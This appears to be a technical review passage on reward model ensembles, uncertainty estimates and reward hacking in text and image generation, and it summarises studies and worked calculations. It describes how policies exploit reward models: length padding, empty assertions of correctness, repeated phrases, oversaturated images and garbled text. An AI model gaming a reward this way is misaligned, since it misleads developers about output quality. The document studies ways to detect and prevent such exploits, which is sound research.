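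Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used controlled pairs like these to test five reward models. Three came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 project of Liu and colleagues, one came from the Allen Institute for AI, and one was an older model built on DeBERTa, a small network. To test for length bias, they collected a correct and a wrong answer of similar length for each mathematics question, then had a language model lengthen the correct one from about 170 words to about 480. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer equally often before and after lengthening. To test for a bias against uncertainty, they put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" in front of otherwise identical answers.

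All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. Hedging the correct answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. An ensemble of these five would therefore discourage a policy from admitting uncertainty, even though the models differ in their underlying networks and some of their training data.

A developer who tracks statistics will find only features that someone has thought to measure. Confidently stated errors, for instance, may have the same length and format as correct answers. The developer should also read a sample of high-scoring outputs, as Eisenstein and colleagues did, and add a statistic for each new pattern.

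### Making the members more different

Using different base models changes some of the errors. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on identical comparisons, starting from either Llama or Gemma, two families of open language models. When scoring one-word answers to a prompt about the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based ones to words about love and relationships. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to narrow this gap substantially.

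Combining a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model should offset part of this bias, though Christian and colleagues didn't build an ensemble. Combining a Qwen-based model with a Gemma-based one would reinforce the bias, because Qwen-based reward models favoured words about relationships even more strongly than Gemma-based ones.

Language models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At that correlation, three models are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones, and adding more models could not raise that number above 1.3. On a benchmark of legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they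 chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Both papers tested models on answering questions, so the figures may not apply to trained reward models.

Afrin and Shihab ran a test closer to reward modelling. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems, and five judges from three model families scored them. At least one answer was correct for about 37% of the problems, but the answer with the highest mean score was correct for only 10%, about 3 percentage points better than the average for a single judge. None of the more elaborate aggregation rules did reliably better than the mean.

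Different training data can reverse an error. In the length test of Fein and colleagues, the older DeBERTa model favoured long answers, while several newer models, trained on data curated to remove that preference, penalised them. Averaging the DeBERTa model with a newer one might cancel some of the bias, but it would also add a lot of noise, because the DeBERTa model was no better than chance at telling correct answers from wrong ones of ordinary length.

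Collecting data on known failures is more promising. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to find answers that one reward model scored highly and a second scored poorly. These included text without punctuation and text with random words in the middle. The researchers paired about 1,000 of these failures with ordinary answers, marked the ordinary answers as preferred, and added the pairs to the preference data for a new reward model. After up to two rounds of this, reinforcement learning could run for three times as many steps without visible reward hacking. However, the search depends on disagreement between the two reward models, so it misses any error that both make. To correct shared errors, a developer can build similar pairs from exploits that show up in output statistics.

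Repeating the process may not remove shared errors. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots. Human comparisons of the newest outputs reduce this risk if the labelers can recognise the flaws.

A third option is to give the members different objectives. Eisenstein and colleagues found that their factuality reward made news summaries shorter, while their preference reward made Reddit summaries longer. Combining the two might limit these changes in length, but they didn't test this. Two objectives can also share a flaw, and a policy may then find outputs that score well on both without being good.

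Developers can remove some shared biases directly from each member. Fein and colleagues calculated the average difference between each model's final internal representations of hedged and unhedged answers. Removing the component along that direction before the scoring layer significantly reduced the bias against uncertainty in all five models. The same method reduced length bias without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. It was much less effective against the tendency to reward agreement with the user, which a single direction doesn't capture well. Developers also have to know about a bias before they can remove it this way.

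For tasks with checkable answers, supplying the true answers to a few problems may protect better than adding evaluators. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, the policy exploited a single evaluator with empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and averaging four evaluators did not stop the exploitation. When the single evaluator's prompt included the true answer for 10% of the mathematics problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. The evaluator worked from written instructions, so it could use a true answer immediately. An ordinary reward model has no such input and would need the same information as additional training comparisons.

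## Checking an ensemble's uncertainty estimates

Aggregation rules that penalise disagreement, such as the variance penalty, help only if the ensemble's members disagree most about the outputs they score wrongly. A developer can test whether this is the case.

The algebra of Afrin and Shihab explains how disagreement can mislead. For k members whose errors have variance s² and correlation ρ, the expected variance of their scores around the mean score is

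s²(1 − ρ)(k − 1)/k,

while the variance of the mean's own error is s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k). The two always add up to s². With five members and s² = 1, a correlation of 0.2 gives a disagreement of 0.64 and an error of 0.36. A correlation of 0.8 gives a disagreement of 0.16 and an error of 0.84. If ρ is about the same for all outputs, disagreement and error rise together as s² rises. If the errors become more alike on the outputs that a policy learns to produce, disagreement can fall while the error grows.

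### Epistemic uncertainty and annotator disagreement

A reward model's prediction of which of two answers people prefer can be uncertain for two reasons. The model may have been trained on too few relevant comparisons, which is called epistemic uncertainty, or people may disagree about which answer is better, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. More data won't reduce the aleatoric kind.

An ensemble can separate them. Let each member predict a probability p that a person picks answer A, and let m be the average of these predictions. The variance of the recorded choice is then

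m(1 − m) = (variance of p across members) + (average of p(1 − p)).

The first term is the epistemic part and the second is the annotator part. The table compares two ensembles that both predict an even split.

| Members' predictions | Epistemic part | Annotator part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

More labels would probably change the second ensemble's predictions but not the first's. A single reward model that predicts 50% gives no way to tell these cases apart.

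Some reward models output a mean and a variance for each answer. *RewardUQ* treats this variance as aleatoric, meaning that it captures noise in the preferences. Penalising it would steer a policy away from answers that divide readers, which is a different aim from avoiding exploits. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes designs that combine such outputs with an ensemble to estimate both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

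### Calibration and confident mistakes

A reward model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often people make the predicted choice. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups predictions with similar probabilities and averages the gap between each group's average prediction and the actual frequency, weighted by group size.

Suppose a reward model makes 100 predictions. In 60 of them it gives its favoured answer a probability of 0.6, and people agree 36 times, or 60% of the time. In the other 40 it gives a probability of 0.9, and people agree 30 times, or 75% of the time. The gaps between probability and agreement are 0 and 0.15. The ECE weights each gap by its share of the predictions, so it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 0.06.

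The ECE uses only the predicted probability, so it doesn't test whether the members' disagreement is informative. To test this, *RewardUQ* gives each answer an interval, which for an ensemble is the mean score plus or minus a multiple of the members' standard deviation. If answer A scores 2.0 ± 0.4 and answer B scores 1.0 ± 0.4, the intervals don't overlap and the prediction counts as confident. If both intervals were ± 0.6, they would overlap and the prediction would count as unsure. The confident-but-wrong rate is the share of all comparisons on which the prediction is both confident and wrong.

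Two ensembles could share the predictions above, with 66 right, 34 wrong and an ECE of 0.06, and still have very different intervals.

| Ensemble | Confident, right | Confident, wrong | Unsure, right | Unsure, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 33 | 6 | 33 | 28 |
| Second | 33 | 17 | 33 | 17 |

The first ensemble is wrong in 15% of its high-confidence predictions and 46% of its low-confidence ones, so its intervals are useful. The second is wrong in 34% of each.

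An ensemble with enormous intervals would never be confidently wrong, because it would never be confident. *RewardUQ* therefore ranks methods by a score that rewards confident right predictions and penalises confident wrong ones:

C₊/(T + 0.2F) − C₋/(F + 0.2T),

where T and F are the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and C₊ and C₋ are the numbers of confident ones among them. The first ensemble scores 0.33 and the second 0.09. *RewardUQ* also measures how far actual frequencies fall outside the range of probabilities that the intervals imply. Very wide intervals do perfectly on this measure too.

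### Four methods on a fixed benchmark

*RewardUQ* compared four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty.

| Method | Where the spread comes from | Underlying network | Largest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small heads | 20 two-layer heads | fixed | 32B |
| Adapters | 8 low-rank adapters | adapted | 4B |
| Dropout sampling | 20 random sets of units switched off before the last layer | fine-tuned | 4B |
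| Bayesian linear head | calculated from the training comparisons | fixed | 32B |

Dropout sampling needs only one trained network, which scores each answer 20 times with different units dropped each time. In this version, the network is a policy trained with DPO, and the reward is based on how much more likely the training made each answer.

The researchers built the models on general Qwen3 language models or on Skywork reward models of the same family, with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained them on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench.

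The Bayesian head had the best ranking score in most settings, but small heads did better after training on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered most. The two methods with a fixed network did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model, but fell behind adapters and dropout sampling when they started from general Qwen3 models. A fixed network can't learn new features, so the head depends on those already there. The Skywork models had already learned from 26 million comparisons, so part of their advantage comes from that data.

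Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Calibration was similar across the four methods, with an ECE below 0.1 at the two sizes the researchers examined closely. This similarity probably arose partly because they chose each method's settings only from those with an ECE below 0.05 on validation data.

They chose not to optimise a policy against any of these models. RewardBench is a fixed set of comparisons, so a good ranking score on it doesn't show that the uncertainty will rise when a policy starts exploiting the reward model.

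### An early negative result

Disagreement between ensemble members can be a poor guide to error, even on ordinary comparisons. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) built ensembles from a single pretrained language model with 417 million parameters. Each member had its own random scoring layer, and its training randomly counted each comparison either twice or not at all.

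They first used the ensemble to choose which comparisons to label. Each method selected 4,096 of about 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. Selecting the comparisons the members disagreed on most did not produce a more accurate reward model than selecting at random. Neither did selecting the comparisons closest to an even split, or letting a randomly chosen member select.

The selection rule could have been at fault, so they tested the uncertainty estimates directly. They trained one reward model on all the human data and used it in place of human labellers, which gave them the exact probability of each label. They then ranked comparisons by how much the ensemble's members disagreed and by the size of the ensemble's error. The correlation between the two rankings was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. Even at 0.36, disagreement explains only about 13% of the variation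 in error. However, the ensemble's predicted probabilities were well calibrated overall.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too alike because they all came from one pretrained network. Training the members on different comparisons made no significant difference. They also argued that disagreement between annotators was often large enough to mask epistemic uncertainty. This would explain why selecting near-even comparisons failed, since the labels for those comparisons were often close to random. They recommended training several pretrained networks or finding a method that tolerates similar members.

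The advantage that Eisenstein and colleagues later found for separately pretrained members supports the first explanation.

The evidence on using ensembles to choose which pairs to label has also become more favourable. The most data-efficient method of Asghari and colleagues used an ensemble of small heads to choose pairs from the latest policy's answers. Gleave and Irving could choose only from existing pairs, which they warned might understate the benefit. Replacing the linear scoring layer with one small head did not improve the other methods, so the heads' greater flexibility alone does not explain the improvement. However, the uncertainty estimates account for only part of that method's saving in labels.

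### Why members agree far from the training data

Far from the training data, an ensemble's members can all extend the same learned pattern and agree on a wrong score, as with the summaries scored by length. Eisenstein and colleagues contrast this with close calls, where members disagree because small differences between them can change which answer wins. They warn that dropout sampling may have the same weakness, and that epistemic neural networks, the family of designs Asghari and colleagues used, may have it too.

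The choice of measure can also hide disagreement. Suppose one member scores answer A 1 point above B and another scores it 2 points above. They predict that 73% and 88% of people will choose A. If the policy exaggerates the feature responsible for A's lead until the gaps are 10 and 20 points, both predictions exceed 99.99%. The difference between the members' leads has grown from 1 point to 10, but their predicted choices are now almost identical. Gleave and Irving measured disagreement between predicted choices, which suits selecting comparisons to label, but a developer monitoring a policy should measure disagreement between scores.

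### Distance-aware and Bayesian estimates

A distance-aware uncertainty estimate rises as an input moves away from the training data. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) points out that an ordinary classifier bases its confidence on distance from the decision boundary. An input unlike anything in training can therefore get a very confident prediction if it lies far from that boundary.

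One remedy is to replace the last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty depends on how similar an input is to the training examples. With a common similarity function, one noise-free training example and a starting variance of 1, the variance at distance d from that example is 1 − e^(−d²). It is 0.01 at a distance of 0.1, 0.63 at 1 and nearly 1 at 3, regardless of the score the model predicts.

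*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) used an approximation to make this practical for large networks. It also constrained the earlier layers to preserve distances between inputs, because the last layer can't detect that an input is unfamiliar if earlier layers have removed what distinguishes it from the training data. Both papers developed the idea for classification, so a developer would still need to test it on reward models.

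*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* used a simpler estimate for reward models. Let e be the list of numbers that the last layer receives for an output. Up to a constant factor, the uncertainty is

√(eᵀM⁻¹e), where M = λI + the sum of eeᵀ over the training outputs,

I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. The uncertainty is large when e points in a direction that was rare in training.

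In a toy case, e has two numbers, all 100 training outputs lie at (1, 0), and λ is 1. A new output at (1, 0) gets an uncertainty of 0.10, and one at (0, 1) gets 1.0. An output at (3, 0) gets only 0.30, although it is farther from the training outputs than (0, 1) is. So this estimate detects new directions better than extreme values in a familiar direction. If the first number tracked length, a policy could pad its answers while keeping the estimated uncertainty low.

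The Bayesian head in *RewardUQ* uses a similar formula but builds the matrix from differences between the two answers in each comparison, which fits the way reward models learn. If both answers in every training pair are polite, the comparisons provide no evidence about the value of politeness, so the uncertainty in that direction stays high.

During PPO, this estimate rose with the gap between proxy and gold reward on both Reddit summaries and assistant answers. But on summaries, disagreement among three smaller models did not rise steadily with the gap.

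The researchers also trained reward models on human preferences and used each kind of uncertainty as a penalty. GPT-4 and people compared the policy trained with the last-layer estimate to the one trained with the ensemble's disagreement. The last-layer policy won 64% of comparisons on summaries and lost 26%. On assistant answers it won 39.5% and lost 31%. Some of this advantage may come from using a larger reward model.

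In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) extended the Bayesian approach beyond the last layer. They trained a low-rank adapter as usual, then estimated how sharply the training loss rises when the adapter's weights move from their trained values. The data barely constrains some combinations of weights, and an output's score has a high variance if it depends on them.

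They tested this in best-of-n sampling with a 70-million-parameter reward model and up to 12,500 answers per prompt. The gold reward eventually fell with the unpenalised single model. Subtracting a multiple of the variance or standard deviation improved it considerably. The penalty grew with n, as expected if the selected answers were becoming less like the training data. A plain ensemble also clearly beat the single model.

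To show why detecting such answers matters, they give an output from a long reinforcement learning run that repeats phrases such as "quality and quality" and scores 7.1 on the proxy but −0.9 on the gold model. They tested the Bayesian penalty only in best-of-n sampling, so it is unclear whether the penalty would have prevented this.

Yang and colleagues also combined the method with an ensemble, treating the members' uncertainties as independent. Under that assumption, five members with a variance of 1 each have a combined variance of 0.2. If their errors had a correlation of 0.6, the correct figure would be 0.68, so the estimate of 0.2 would be far too low.

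### Disagreement during online training

Low disagreement can accompany large errors, and high disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that outputs are far from the training data. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with DPO, using three values of the coefficient that keeps the policy close to its starting point. It then trained each version further against the mean score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models and measured true performance on mathematics problems.

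Average disagreement during this second stage was 1.80 at the weakest setting, 2.03 at the middle one and 2.09 at the strongest. The outputs' average distance from the centre of the reward models' training data fell from about 0.175 at the weakest setting to about 0.163 at the strongest. In this experiment, disagreement was therefore higher for the policies whose outputs looked more familiar. However, the researchers measured distance before the second stage and disagreement during it, so the outputs may have moved in between. Distance from the centre of a varied dataset is also a crude measure of familiarity.

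The paper's main conclusion is that cautious early training makes later reward hacking worse. Its measure of cumulative damage rises from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8 across the three settings. This evidence is weak because three results would fall in this order by chance one time in six. The second-stage penalty also grew with the coefficient, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of early training.

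The damage measure also has problems. It starts from the proxy reward minus the true reward, each divided by the size of its starting value. This gap was mostly negative, which by the paper's definition means that the true reward did better than the proxy, but the text interprets it the other way. At the weakest setting the gap reached about −3 million, which suggests that one of the starting values was close to zero.

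The proposed mechanism is that a stronger coefficient makes outputs less varied, but the paper's derivation implies the opposite, and the measured variety before the second stage was almost the same at all three settings. Sahoo and colleagues report that disagreement and the gap were correlated over time, but they describe the correlations only as moderate, higher and highest. The experiment is therefore no substitute for comparing disagreement with error on one's own policy's outputs.

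### Testing disagreement on the optimised policy

The check needs outputs from the starting policy and from several stages of optimisation, along with gold scores from people or from an evaluator whose training data and pretrained network differ from the ensemble's. For each prompt, the developer averages the scores that each model, including the gold model, gives to a few of the starting policy's outputs. The developer subtracts this average from that model's scores to remove differences in zero point. The developer also divides each model's scores by their standard deviation on the starting policy's outputs, as when building the ensemble.

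The error on an output is then the ensemble's mean score minus the gold score, and the disagreement is the standard deviation of the members' scores. A rank correlation between the two shows whether the ensemble overrates the outputs on which its members disagree. With 400 outputs from different prompts, the estimated correlation is accurate to within about 0.1. Sorting the outputs by disagreement and averaging the error in each quarter also helps, as in this invented example.

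| Outputs from | Lowest disagreement | Second quarter | Third quarter | Highest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Optimised policy | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Disagreement between the ensemble's members is a useful warning here before optimisation but nearly useless afterwards, so a developer who tested it only on the starting policy would trust it too much.

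The developer should calculate the correlation between disagreement and error separately at each stage of training. Both often rise as training proceeds, so pooling the stages can produce a strong correlation even if disagreement can't distinguish good outputs from bad ones at any single stage. A rise in average disagreement may still be a useful signal to stop training, but it doesn't justify penalising individual outputs.

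Held-out human comparisons do not include a gold score for each answer, but the developer can measure how much the ensemble's members disagree about the score gap between the two answers and check whether the ensemble picks the wrong answer more often when that disagreement is large. This check works best among comparisons with similar average gaps. Otherwise, it may mostly pick out close calls, where people are divided and any reward model will often be wrong.

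A noisy gold score makes disagreement look less useful than it is. If independent noise in the gold score accounts for half the variance of the measured error, a true linear correlation of 0.5 between disagreement and error will appear as about 0.35. Before dismissing the ensemble's uncertainty estimates, the developer should repeat the check with a less noisy gold score, such as the average of several people's ratings.

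If the correlation persists on optimised outputs, a penalty on disagreement is worth trying. The developer then has to repeat the check on a policy trained with that penalty, because the policy can still exploit errors on which the members agree. If the correlation disappears, a stronger penalty won't help, and the budget is better spent on new human comparisons of the overrated outputs.

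## Data scaling and ensembles in image generation

Reward models for images learn from comparisons, as text reward models do, but much of the evidence on data and ensembles in image generation uses language models or other reward models as judges instead of humans. Image researchers also often combine reward models that separate groups trained on separate data, whereas the text experiments mostly combined models trained on the same comparisons.

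### From a thousand prompts to millions of votes

In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of dataset size. Over two months, trained annotators ranked 4 to 9 pictures for each of 8,878 prompts from real users, which gave about 137,000 comparisons. The researchers built reward models on BLIP and CLIP, two networks pretrained on captioned pictures, and tested them on 466 prompts kept out of training.

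| Prompts used for training | Accuracy with BLIP | Accuracy with CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 54.8% |
| 1,000 | 63.1% | not tested |
| 2,000 | 63.2% | not tested |
| 4,000 | 64.7% | 61.9% |
| 8,000 | 65.1% | 63.0% |

The first 1,000 prompts produced nearly three quarters of BLIP's total gain. Between 1,000 and 8,000 prompts, accuracy rose by 0.7 points per doubling, a little less than the 1 point that Bai and colleagues found for chat replies. The gains were uneven, but they could just as well have been constant per doubling, because the test set has only 6,399 comparisons and each accuracy has a standard error of at least 0.6 points. BLIP with 1,000 prompts did as well as CLIP with 8,000, so switching from CLIP to BLIP helped about as much as doubling the data three times.

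Two of the annotators agreed with each other 65.3% of the time, and the finished reward model agreed with an annotator equally often. The model may still have had room to improve, because by the bounds for text datasets, this rate of agreement between annotators puts the ceiling on the model's own agreement with an annotator anywhere between 65% and 78%.

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected a larger dataset, *Pick-a-Pic*, from people making pictures for themselves. In their free web application, a user types a prompt, sees two pictures and picks one or declares a tie. The application then replaces the rejected picture with a new one, and the user chooses again. The researchers trained a reward model called PickScore on 583,747 of these choices, from 4,375 users and 37,523 prompts.

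PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, with half a point given when either the prediction or the user's label, but not both, was a tie. The researchers' friends and colleagues scored 68.0% on the same task, but they didn't know what the users who wrote the prompts had in mind, and with only 500 test examples, the 2.5-point gap could be chance. ImageReward scored 61.1%, barely above the 60.8% of a CLIP network with no preference training. Training on expert rankings evidently did little to help it predict ordinary users' choices.

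People also compared pictures that PickScore selected from a batch with pictures that the image model produced without selection. The selected pictures won 71.4% of comparisons. This is direct human evidence that the reward model helps under light optimisation.

Later reward models used even more data. *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared nine public reward models on inpainting, the task of filling in a masked part of a picture. For each masked picture, an inpainting model produced 16 candidates, and the reward model being tested chose the best and the worst. The researchers then trained the inpainting model on these pairs with DPO, using the same settings for every reward model. GPT-4 scored the results out of 100. The table shows scores on the BrushBench benchmark for two inpainting models, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, trained with four of the nine reward models.

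| Reward model | Human preference data | BrushNet | FLUX.1 Fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | none | 79.4 | 83.9 |
| ImageReward | 137,000 comparisons | 80.3 | 84.2 |
| PickScore | over 500,000 choices | 82.7 | 84.2 |
| HPSv2 | 798,000 choices | 79.9 | 84.7 |
| HPSv3 | 1.5 million comparisons | 80.6 | 84.6 |

The scores don't follow the amount of training data. HPSv3 used about twice as many judgements as its predecessor and a much larger network, with 7 billion parameters, but the two led to almost the same results. The reward models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of data quantity, and most gaps for FLUX.1 Fill are about as large as the variation between repeated evaluations. Still, the comparison shows that a developer can't rank public reward models by training set size.

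The most useful data-scaling curve comes from Ban and colleagues, because it measures the trained policies instead of the reward model's accuracy. They saved their 27-billion-parameter reward model at several points during a single pass over its training data, then trained FLUX.2-dev against each saved version. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the resulting images with those of the original FLUX.2-dev on 1,000 prompts.

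| Votes seen by the reward model | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53.7% |
| 100,000 | 60.7% |
| 500,000 | 61.1% |
| 5.6 million | 64.2% |

The first tenfold increase in data added 7 points to the win rate. The next 56-fold increase added 3.5, or about 2 points per tenfold. The gains therefore shrink but continue, although each win rate has a margin of error of about 2.5 points and comes from a single training run. The win rates are also slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the best of five stages of each run using the same prompts on which they reported results.

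In these runs, the reward combined preference data with checklists of questions about whether the picture contained what the prompt asked for and, for strict prompts, nothing else. With all 5.6 million votes but no checklists, the win rate was only 50.7%. Adding the checklists raised it by 13.5 points, more than the 10.5 points gained from using 560 times as many votes. A prompt-following checklist alone gave a win rate of 36.6%, so combining the two kinds of reward worked better than using either alone.

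Ban and colleagues ran the same recipe with PickScore, a reward model trained on about a tenth as many votes as their own. With Gemini as the judge, the policy trained with their own reward model had the higher win rate, 64.2% to 58.1%. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the policy trained with PickScore did better, 61.1% to 56.1%. Both gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, so whether ten times the data helped depends on which language model does the judging.

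In human votes on the public comparison website, FLUX.2-dev trained with the complete method gained 57 rating points over the original, or 69 after the researchers averaged its weights with those of a second policy. Under the website's rating formula, a 69-point lead means winning about 60% of direct comparisons. These votes confirm that the method as a whole improved the pictures, but they come from the same website that supplied the reward model's training data. The researchers did not run this test on the policies trained on fewer votes.

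### What exploits look like in pictures

Hong and colleagues trained the image model Janus-Pro against several kinds of reward. Training against HPS, a preference reward model, produced vivid backgrounds and unrealistically saturated colours. As the HPS score rose, scores for whether the right objects were present fell, and after about 1,200 steps measured quality also began to collapse. When the reward came from an object detector, which checks that the picture contains the requested objects, scenes instead became simple and centred on the object, with less variety and lower scores for beauty.

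Structural flaws, such as overlapping outlines of the same object or a human body with a bear's head, appeared under every reward the researchers tried. Their 202 human-labelled pairs of clean and flawed pictures help explain why. The table shows how often each reward model scored the clean picture higher.

| Reward model | Clean picture higher | Equal scores | Flawed picture higher |
|---|---|---|---|
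| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| Prompt-match judge | 39 | 149 | 14 |

The detector and the prompt-match judge gave equal scores to about 70% of the pairs. A duplicated limb doesn't stop a detector from finding a person, so training a policy on the detector's score doesn't discourage duplicated limbs.

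Hong and colleagues detected artifacts better with about 200 labelled pictures than HPS had with hundreds of thousands of preferences. They asked a general vision-language model with 7 billion parameters whether a picture contained unrealistic artifacts, and automatically tuned the question's wording on the labelled pictures. The reward is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". It was higher for the clean picture in 161 of the 202 pairs. That figure is too high if some of the pictures used for tuning also appear in the pairs, but the gap to HPS is large. A small set of labels on a known flaw can be more useful than a large set of general preferences in which that flaw rarely decides the choice.

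Ban and colleagues found subtler exploits in the much stronger FLUX.2-dev: garbled text and a drift towards photographic style. Training on preferences alone also made the policy leave out requested content. Its images remained at least as attractive as the original model's, but their win rate for following the prompt fell below 50% and kept falling. A single score for overall appeal allows this because a gain in beauty can outweigh a missing object.

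Ban and colleagues built one detector for garbled text and another for the drift in style. To detect garbled text, a vision-language model checks each picture on its own. Drift in style is harder to judge from one picture, so the model compares the output with the original policy's picture for the same prompt, in both orders, and reports which looks more photographic. This comparison applies only if the prompt asks for a non-photographic style.

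The way detectors entered the reward made a large difference. Ban and colleagues first put the preference scores on a common scale with an average of zero. If a detector flagged an output, they lowered any positive score to 0 and left negative scores unchanged. Passing the detectors added nothing to the score. The policy's win rate was 63.5% with this veto, but 52.6% when they instead added a separate reward for passing the detectors. The separate reward probably did worse because it gave the policy one more score to exploit.

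The veto did not raise the overall win rate above the 64.2% achieved without it. The policy trained with the veto won more often on text and prompt-following, while the earlier policy won more often on composition and style. The two policies clearly lost to the original model on 204 and 234 prompts, but only 92 of these prompts were the same. Averaging the two policies' weights brought the win rate to 66.0%, while averaging the weights from two stages of a single run gave 64.4%. Unlike WARM, which averages reward models, this method averages policies and so requires two complete training runs.

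### Mixing reward models trained on different data

A mixture of public reward models can include members with opposite biases, unlike an ensemble trained on one set of comparisons. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) traced such a difference to the training data in *Follow-Your-Preference++*, an extended version of the inpainting study. They sampled 1,000 comparisons from each of the HPSv2 and PickScore training sets and had GPT-4 rate every picture for brightness, composition and colour. In the HPSv2 data, the preferred pictures scored 4.1 points higher on colour and 3.6 points higher on composition than the rejected ones. In the PickScore data, the differences were −0.2 for colour and 0.2 for composition.

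The inpainting models trained with each reward differed in the same direction. HPSv2 led to bright, detailed, colourful pictures, and PickScore to dimmer and plainer ones. The two rewards suited different starting policies. BrushNet's pictures were already vivid, so HPSv2 made them too vivid, while FLUX.1 Fill produced plain pictures that benefited from extra colour.

A mixture poses a practical problem because its members' scores have different units and zero points. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two pictures for a prompt about an apple and a deer. People had labelled the first as matching the prompt and the second as not matching.

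| Reward model | Matching picture | Non-matching picture |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.227 | 0.208 |
| ImageReward | 0.800 | 1.453 |
| Mean of the two | 0.514 | 0.831 |

PickScore is right and ImageReward is wrong. The mean of the raw scores is also wrong because ImageReward's scores vary over a far wider range, so averaging is in effect the same as using ImageReward alone. For a second prompt, about a book and a teddy bear, all four reward models tested scored the non-matching picture higher, so no weighting of them could have corrected the error.

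Their method, TextNorm, puts the members on one scale and also uses each reward model to check itself. A language model writes several prompts that resemble the original but mean something else, such as "three dogs" when the original asks for two. The reward model scores the picture against all of them. With r₀ for the score on the original prompt and r₁ to r_m for the others, the new reward is

e^(r₀/τ) / (e^(r₀/τ) + e^(r₁/τ) + … + e^(r_m/τ)),

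where τ is a number the developer picks. The result always lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose two pictures both score 2.0 for "two dogs". The first shows two dogs and scores 0.5 for "three dogs" and −1 for "two cats". The second shows three dogs and scores 2.4 for "three dogs" and −1 for "two cats". With τ at 1, the first picture gets a reward of 0.79 and the second gets 0.39. The second picture's reward is lower because it fits "three dogs" better than "two dogs".

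Kim and colleagues combined the normalised scores of ImageReward and PickScore by taking either their mean or their mean minus a variance penalty. They tested the combined scores on 27,500 pictures for 550 prompts, with three people labelling each picture. The table gives the chance that a picture matching a prompt outscores one that doesn't match it.

| Reward | Chance of scoring the matching picture higher |
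|---|---|
| PickScore | 76.4% |
| PickScore, normalised with unrelated prompts | 64.1% |
| PickScore, normalised with similar prompts | 78.0% |
| Both reward models, normalised with similar prompts | 82.2% |

Adding the second reward model brought a larger gain than normalising the first. The comparison doesn't include normalised ImageReward alone, so part of the gain could come from ImageReward benefiting from normalisation rather than from combining the two models. The researchers also lightly tuned τ and the penalty on the benchmark itself. Using unrelated prompts made results worse, probably because almost any picture scores far higher on its own prompt than on an unrelated one, so the new reward is close to 1 for good and bad pictures alike.

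People provided these labels and also judged the trained policies. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 30 prompts, and three annotators compared 60 sets of pictures from each pair of models. When the researchers fine-tuned on the highest-scoring pictures from a fixed batch, TextNorm won on matching the prompt about twice as often as it lost, with similar image quality. In reinforcement learning, its lead on matching the prompt was larger, but image quality suffered. The researchers suspect that their labels were the cause, since annotators had mainly judged whether pictures matched the prompt. Using two reward models and a penalty for disagreement did not prevent the drop in quality under this stronger optimisation.

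Hong and colleagues tried combining HPS and the object detector, which measure different things. GPT-4o scored the pictures on a public benchmark whose overall score is weighted 70% for matching the prompt, 20% for realism and 10% for beauty.

| Reward used in training | Realism, 1B model | Overall, 1B model | Realism, 7B model | Overall, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.355 | 0.278 | 0.547 | 0.469 |
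| HPS | 0.452 | 0.359 | 0.475 | 0.451 |
| Object detector | 0.410 | 0.329 | 0.517 | 0.469 |
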